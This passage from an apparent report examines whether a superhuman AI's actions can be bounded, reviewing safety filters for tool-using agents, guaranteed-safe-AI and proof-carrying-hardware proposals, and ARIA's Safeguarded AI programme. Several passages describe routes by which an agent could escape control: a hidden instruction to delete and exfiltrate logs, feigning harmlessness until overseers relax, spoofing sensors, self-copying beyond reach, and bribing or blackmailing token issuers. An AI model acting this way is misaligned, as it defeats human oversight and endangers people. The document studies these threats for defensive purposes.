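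*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes closest to the reversed game, though it calls the AI agent the controller and this report calls it the opponent. The paper's filter sits between the agent and its software tools and lists the tool calls the agent may make in each state, which determines the size of the disturbance set W at that state. In the four-state game, limiting the opponent at a single state was enough to make the kernel nonempty.

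They build the filter in four steps:

1. Engineers describe the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files or has obtained confirmation.
2. Logs of past tasks show how often each tool call led from one state to another. Each estimate gets a margin of error. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the method treats all of its listed outcomes as possible, with any probabilities.
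3. A calculation finds the highest risk of irreversible harm that any agent could cause within a fixed number of steps.
4. If the risk is above a chosen budget, the method forbids one more action and repeats the calculation.

The third step resembles the deletion procedure, with probabilities in place of yes and no. Let $D(s)$ be the calls permitted in state $s$, and let $C(s,a)$ be the set of outcome probabilities that the logs can't rule out. The highest risk over $k$ steps is

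$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\, V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $V_k$ is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has halted, and $V_0$ is 0 in every other state.

Baheri and Wei prove that, with a chosen level of confidence in the logs, this number bounds the risk from every agent that the filter restricts, however the agent chooses among the permitted calls. On a grid of 49 cells, where they could compute the true risk, the certified bound was 7.2 per cent and the exact worst case was 0.9 per cent. An adversary that played perfectly caused harm in 1.0 per cent of 40,000 runs.

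Another test used a file system with seven agents: one scripted program and six set-ups of Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In some runs, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete important logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent, depending on the agent. With it, none of the agents did harm in 1,050 runs.

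The guarantee covers a single task of at most ten tool calls in the file system, with a risk budget of 5 per cent. If every task used its full budget and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 tasks would be 99.4 per cent. The proof assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. Baheri and Wei devised a statistical test of this assumption, but they stress that the test can only refute it, not confirm it.

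None of these studies tests a superhuman opponent. Their opponents are simulated road users, trained robots, a human playing against a robot, small language models and a perfect adversary on a tiny grid. A superhuman agent could do no more harm on that grid than the perfect adversary did, but only because both would be limited to the same moves.

### The less capable side draws up the list

When the AI is the controller, it estimates what people might do and can draw on large amounts of data about human behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac expect the assurances to get stronger as AI models improve. When people are the controller, they have to estimate what a more capable agent might do, and improvements in AI make their estimate less reliable. Baheri and Wei's method has the same requirement on a small scale, because engineers must list every possible outcome of a tool call. Listing extra outcomes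 only makes the filter stricter, but omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, measured what happens when an opponent acts outside the assumed range. A simulated car approaches a person who may be a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider. The car updates its beliefs about the person and stops preparing for a type whose probability falls below 20 per cent. The safe set covers the physical state and the car's beliefs together, so the calculation allows for a person who deliberately keeps the car uncertain. But it assumes the person never makes a move that only a discarded type could make.

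| Car's policy | Failures, person within the range | Failures, person outside it | Average time, person within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares only for the likeliest type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 seconds |
| Uses the safe set over beliefs | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 seconds |
| Always prepares for both types | 0% | 0% | 6.3 seconds |

Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated trials. The car that used its beliefs was faster than the most cautious car, but it was vulnerable when the assumption failed. In the reversed game, an agent could behave harmlessly until its overseers stopped preparing for a hostile one. Overseers could prevent this by always preparing for every type of agent they had thought of. They would still be unprepared for other types, and the larger disturbance set might leave them with an empty kernel.

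### Beliefs that have to track the world

A safe set over beliefs guarantees only that the controller never comes to believe that it has failed. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the failure set $F$, which the AI infers, from a true failure set $F^*$ of situations in which a person really does come to harm. Their theorem concerns $F$. To protect people, it needs a further condition:

$$\text{the true situation is in } F^* \ \Longrightarrow\ z \in F.$$

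Suppose an opponent in the heated room makes the thermometer always show 20 °C. The heater stays at 1.5 degrees an hour, the setting that would hold the room at 20. The opponent then opens a window that cools the room by 0.7 degrees an hour. The room sinks towards 13 °C and drops below 18 within four hours, while the controller's estimate stays in the middle of the safe range. With an accurate thermometer, the controller could have turned the heater up and kept the room at 18 or above indefinitely. The real room's viability kernel was not empty, but the controller failed because it was using the wrong state.

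Beliefs can also fail in this way without any deception. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter trained with an infrared camera succeeded in all 20 trials. A filter that had only an ordinary colour camera failed in 85 per cent, because its images hardly showed temperature, so its learned state largely left it out.

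Sensors can also show a failure only after it has happened. The same researchers had a robot tilt an opaque bottle of rice. A model with only a colour camera rated a spill as unlikely before more than half of the movements that caused one.

A model can also make confident but wrong predictions about situations unlike its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a model predicting that a car would drive into an unfamiliar danger zone and then jump to a safe place. They therefore train several networks to predict the next state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure that must be avoided. They set the threshold for disagreement using data that resemble the training data. A strategic opponent has no reason to stay close to such data, and it would get past this defence if it found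 a danger that all the networks wrongly predicted was safe.

Similar methods exist for the text that language models write. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses a trained classifier to determine which of a model's internal states count as failures. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers a model towards a learned safe set, disclaims a worst-case guarantee. Safety data are finite, and an internal state that the classifier rates as safe can still produce unsafe text.

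A controller can protect people without precise beliefs if it keeps a list of possible situations that always includes the true one, and counts a belief as a failure whenever any situation on the list is a failure. The drawback is that the controller must be more cautious. If a chatbot doesn't know whether a bowl is metal, it has to either treat every bowl as dangerous or accept the dangerous ones along with the rest.

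*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proves a lower bound on how many safe cases a filter must refuse when its internal state doesn't distinguish them from unsafe ones. To refuse every unsafe case in the data, the filter must also refuse at least the safe cases that share an internal state with an unsafe case. In an experiment in one environment, an internal state trained separately for safety mixed up fewer safe cases with unsafe ones, and its filter refused fewer safe actions.

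An opponent that hides enough information can leave the safe set over beliefs empty, even when a better-informed controller could stay safe. In the two-button example, a controller that can't tell which button is fatal has no choice that is safe in the worst case.

### A fallback that still works

Baheri and Wei assume that halting always works and is always safe. Under this assumption, a filter that permits only halting has zero risk, so a safe set exists whatever the logs contain. They call this filter "safe and useless" and look for one that permits as much as possible. But the useless filter is enough to show that the safe set is nonempty, so that result rests mainly on the assumption about halting.

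A superhuman agent might make that assumption false. If it had copied itself to computers outside its overseers' reach, an order to halt would stop only one copy. The order also passes through equipment the agent could seize, like the jet's actuators.

Growth in the agent's abilities can also undermine the safety filter, which relies on a fallback that passed the check at one step still working at the next. A check against last month's disturbance set W doesn't guarantee this if the agent has since gained new moves, and the fallback may already be inadequate by the time overseers repeat the check.

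Halting can also be unsafe in itself, as it is for a car at speed. If people came to rely on an agent to run a power grid, switching it off could cause the harm they wanted to prevent. They could make halting safe by maintaining a backup way to run the grid, but they would need a backup for every task they handed over.

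## Whether a superhuman agent's actions can be bounded

Every guarantee in the earlier cases depends on a known disturbance set W, such as the legal moves in checkers, and nobody has a list of the actions available to a superhuman agent.

The controller doesn't need an exact list, though, because a rule that works against a larger set also works against any set inside it. To bound the agent's actions usefully, someone has to find a set $\hat W$ such that

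- everything the agent could do lies in $\hat W$, and
- the worst-case kernel against $\hat W$ is nonempty.

Either condition is easy to meet on its own, the first by allowing for every conceivable event and the second by listing only a few moves.

### What no agent can do

Some limits apply to every agent, however intelligent. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue from the fact that no AI can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They take cryptography as their model because cryptographers already define an adversary's powers precisely and prove what it cannot do.

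Suppose an agent wants to read a file that someone has encrypted with a random 256-bit key, and it tries every key in turn. By Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information takes at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

at room temperature, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. A machine that runs on 1 kilowatt can therefore erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ bits a second. Even if each trial took only one erasure, trying all $2^{256}$ keys would take

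$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{77}}{3.5 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3 \times 10^{53} \text{ seconds},$$

or about $10^{46}$ years. Intelligence doesn't shorten this search, because nothing about a random key makes one guess better than another.

A growing power supply wouldn't make the search feasible either. If the supply doubled every four months, the agent would need the sun's entire output after 26 years, and even with that output the search would take about $3 \times 10^{22}$ years. Physical law therefore limits this kind of strength, whereas the earlier example of endless doubling had no limit. The defender can also keep up with little effort, since each extra bit in the key doubles the agent's work.

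The worst-case kernel in this game is empty because the agent's first guess could be right, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. A 1-kilowatt machine that guessed for a billion years would have about a 1 in $10^{37}$ chance of guessing correctly.

The calculation covers only exhaustive search on an ordinary computer at room temperature. A colder machine uses less energy for each erasure, and a reversible computer could in principle avoid most erasures. A large quantum computer could find the key in roughly $2^{128}$ steps. At one erasure per step and the same kilowatt of power, the search would take about 30 million years. A longer key would restore the margin of safety, but a bound can change this much when the opponent has a different kind of machine.

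A flaw in the cipher could matter far more, and nobody has proved that common ciphers have no shortcut for breaking them. The one-time pad is an exception because it combines the message with a random key of the same length, used only once. Every possible message then fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of computing reveals the right one. But even a one-time pad fails if the agent steals the key or persuades someone to hand it over. People also choose bad keys. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that protected US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years.

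Outside cryptography, physical limits are usually too loose to protect anyone, so a useful bound needs barriers that people build. No signal travels faster than light, but light could reach the far side of the Earth in about 0.07 seconds. Logging in with a stolen password takes no more energy than logging in with one's own. The laws of physics also permit deadly viruses and nuclear explosions, so if $\hat W$ contained everything physically possible, the kernel would be empty.

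### Hardware that checks proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro propose using mathematical proofs to limit what a superhuman agent can do. Hardware would run only *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification. Laboratory machines, drones and factories would also require a proof before each sensitive action. An AI could write the programs and find the proofs, but it would not write the program that checks the proofs. Such a checker can be very short, and one that they cite has 300 lines.

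In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and release it from drones. Under their scheme, the AI that designs molecules, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, so the attack would have to get past all of them.

They compare a chip that cannot run forbidden code to a universe that cannot contain a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy instead used perpetual motion to argue that lasting safety is impossible. The chip comparison holds only if the chip matches its design. They cite an attack in which an extra component hidden in a chip eventually opens a back door. A proof about the original design would still be correct, but it would not apply to the altered chip.

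They also argue that safety requires proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof exists that it always stays safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. This resembles the theorem that in games on finite graphs, from each position, one of the two players has a winning strategy. The argument shows why a controller would want a proof, but not that anyone can find one or that the computer will behave like its formal description.

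Their programme needs precise models of the hardware, of unacceptable outcomes and of "the capabilities of an adversary". Those capabilities are W, so the proof assumes a bound on the opponent and cannot establish one. They acknowledge that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so they want networks that survive the loss of some parts. A device could also erase its secret keys when its sensors detect tampering, but an opponent could then disable it by deliberately triggering the sensors.

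### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader proposal based on the same idea. It defines a family of methods with three components, which correspond closely to the parts of a kernel calculation.

| Component | What it provides | Counterpart here |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world | The function $f$ and the set $\hat W$ |
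| Safety specification | A description of which effects are acceptable | The constraint set K |
| Verifier | A proof, or a bound on the probability of failure | A proof that the state stays in K |

The AI does not act on the world directly, because the verifier must approve any output first. People therefore have to bound what the approved outputs could do, rather than list everything a superhuman mind might think of.

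Such a gate can define the set of moves W exactly, but the controller also needs to know $f$, which determines their effects. An AI that may only answer yes or no has two moves, and people can prepare for both. An AI that may write 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and the space, has about $10^{1431}$ moves. That set is just as well defined, but nobody can say what each text would lead its readers to do.

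Dalrymple and colleagues handle uncertain effects by making the world model cautious. Since no model predicts people accurately, the world model can include a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier checks that an action is safe under each of them. If the set contains the true behaviour, the guarantee holds without needing to predict which one will occur. However, if the model is very cautious, the verifier may reject every action. For example, if the model allows that a reader might respond to any message by hurting someone, the verifier will reject every message.

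"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 4, it is a simplification proved consistent with the fundamental laws of physics. At level 5 there is no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. That is possible for a claim that a program never outputs a number above 100, but not for a claim that its output never hurts anyone, because harm depends on what the world is like.

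They also give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI that could carry out elaborate plans against people would need accurate predictions, so if such an AI is possible, good world models are too. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

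The reply about elaborate plans is the least convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to disaster, while a defender's model has to cover all of them. Accurate models might also exist only inside the agent, where people couldn't read them.

The reply about uncertainty is weaker over long periods. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps has at least a probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of being safe in reality. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000 and each step is a day, this lower bound is 96 per cent after one year, 69 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after a hundred.

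They suggest approving an AI for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes a new check. This helps in the long run only if the model improves between checks. They also want a monitor that watches for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over.

### Where the work stood in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described in the sources is a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. Dalrymple was its first director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying gatekeeper.

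The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) reported that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the task. Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and moved the programme's emphasis to cybersecurity.

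Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million once meant for machine learning now goes to software tools that many AI agents can use to produce and check proofs. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

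The approach has had some success with software. Researchers in an earlier American programme put formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, into real vehicles, among them a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers. The difficulty was that proofs took far more human effort as systems grew. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

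A verified firewall would bound what an attacker could do to one kind of target through one channel. That set of moves is much smaller than everything a superhuman agent could do, and people can write it down. But Ammann lists as an open question how far the method can extend beyond cybersecurity.

### What a proof about a model leaves out

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the software engineer Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain errors in the landing software, but the proof did not cover a faulty transistor, the Martian weather or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the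 risk.

His example of a hard problem is a DNA synthesiser that provably makes nothing harmful. Predicting what a new virus would do, he argues, would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the biology some proposals require would take something like a thousand years of progress.

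A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks a harder problem than the one Dalrymple and colleagues need to solve. One of their examples is a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulated body. The objection is only partly right, because the same paper also mentions a system that would keep the risk from any sequence below a set bound. An agent could get around a list of known pathogens by designing a new one. Limiting the synthesiser to an approved list of sequences would prevent this without any simulation, but biologists could no longer use it to try new sequences.

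Another dispute is whether a safety proof can rely on current physics. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that such a proof might become irrelevant when physics changes. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro answers a similar doubt by citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, up to energies about ten billion times that of a chemical bond.

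A commenter answers that someone can know the laws of physics without knowing their consequences. For example, someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen an experiment with water could not work out how it freezes under pressure. Another commenter defends Omohundro's view of the laws and thinks an unlimited computer could calculate the freezing point, but probably agrees that the difficulty of deriving consequences from the laws rules out formal verification. Calculations that nobody can carry out are therefore a bigger worry than revisions to physics.

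Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design programs and machines so that proofs about them are feasible. This makes the problem easier wherever people control the design, but they did not design the human body or most of the world in which an agent would act.

Even in software, where everything follows exact rules, a proof about one program may not protect another. A commenter imagines a verified program that sends a series of harmless-looking requests to a remote server. If the server has an undiscovered bug, those requests might break it. To rule this out, the proof would have to describe every system the program could reach, including flaws nobody has found yet. In the terms used here, $f$ is unknown even though the program's moves are known.

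Omohundro responds that he aims to secure the targets, so that the server has no such bug. If every important system carried a proof of its security, an attacker's cleverness would matter much less. Another commenter doubts that this would be enough, since an agent could build its own factories underground or in space, out of reach of any verified infrastructure. Omohundro concedes that hidden AI could be a huge problem. His design for lasting safety requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger to come before that infrastructure exists.

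A proof also has to describe the machine that is running. Dickson points out that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether a proof applies to the system at the other end. He thinks checking would take continuous physical inspections, which the leading AI companies would probably refuse. Ammann treats this as a research problem and hopes cryptographic methods will let outsiders check a proof without seeing a company's secrets.

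People can be wrong even about barriers they built around a system themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers spent several months evaluating ChatGPT in detail, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Newer research has not settled whether people can build adequate world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent can learn both a model of its surroundings and a simpler version that people can analyse formally. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error of the simplification. A controller who knows this error can enlarge $\hat W$ to allow for it. But the paper is a proposal for future research, and the error may be much larger in situations that an opponent seeks out than in the familiar ones where it was measured.

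*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, October 2026), a survey citing 163 works, concludes more cautiously that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through the model's observations, its memory, or how it evaluates and carries out plans, and they can persist when the model updates itself.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but much less with modelling, where he sees the main difficulty. ARIA stopped funding specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly, which fits his expectation about proofs. Faster proofs make verification easier where people already have a good model, but they do not provide the missing list of what a superhuman agent could do to a world that nobody can model in full.

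### States in which the agent does not exist

Even if people cannot bound a free agent's actions, the kernel might still contain states in which nobody has built the agent or in which it cannot yet act. In a simple model with three states, the agent is absent, confined, or free. If a free agent can force a disaster, the deletion procedure removes the free state. If a confined agent can always escape, the procedure then removes the confined state too. The state with no agent survives if the controller has a rule that prevents anyone from building one.

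The kernel would then consist of that state alone, just as limiting the opponent at a single state was enough in the four-state game. So someone can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence and still believe that the kernel is nonempty.

Confining an agent depends on barriers and on the people who run them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working. If the tokens expired quickly, the issuer could stop an AI by withholding them. But Tegmark and Omohundro also expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so the agent might use those methods to get tokens from the issuer.

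In states where no superhuman agent exists, the opponents are human developers. Their disturbance set is much easier to estimate than a superhuman agent's, because they need money, electricity and large numbers of specialised chips, and they are no cleverer than the people trying to stop them. A worst-case analysis treats them as hostile, as it did platoon B on the motorway, but they don't want to cause a disaster and may respond to laws, incentives and arguments. Whether people can keep the world in this state is a political question outside the scope of control theory.

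In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose enforcing such a rule in hardware. Makers of powerful chips would have to ensure that the chips could not run any program without a proof that it met the standard. Artificial general intelligence would in effect be banned until someone could supply that proof.

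The main objection is that the ban would have to work everywhere, since one developer beyond its reach could build the agent. Ammann's programme once aimed to build agreement on a gatekeeper for powerful AI, but she now considers timely international consensus less likely. The ban could also have to restrain more developers over time. If building the agent cost 100 billion dollars today and the cost halved every year, it would cost about 100 million after ten years, which thousands of governments and companies could afford instead of only a few of the largest.
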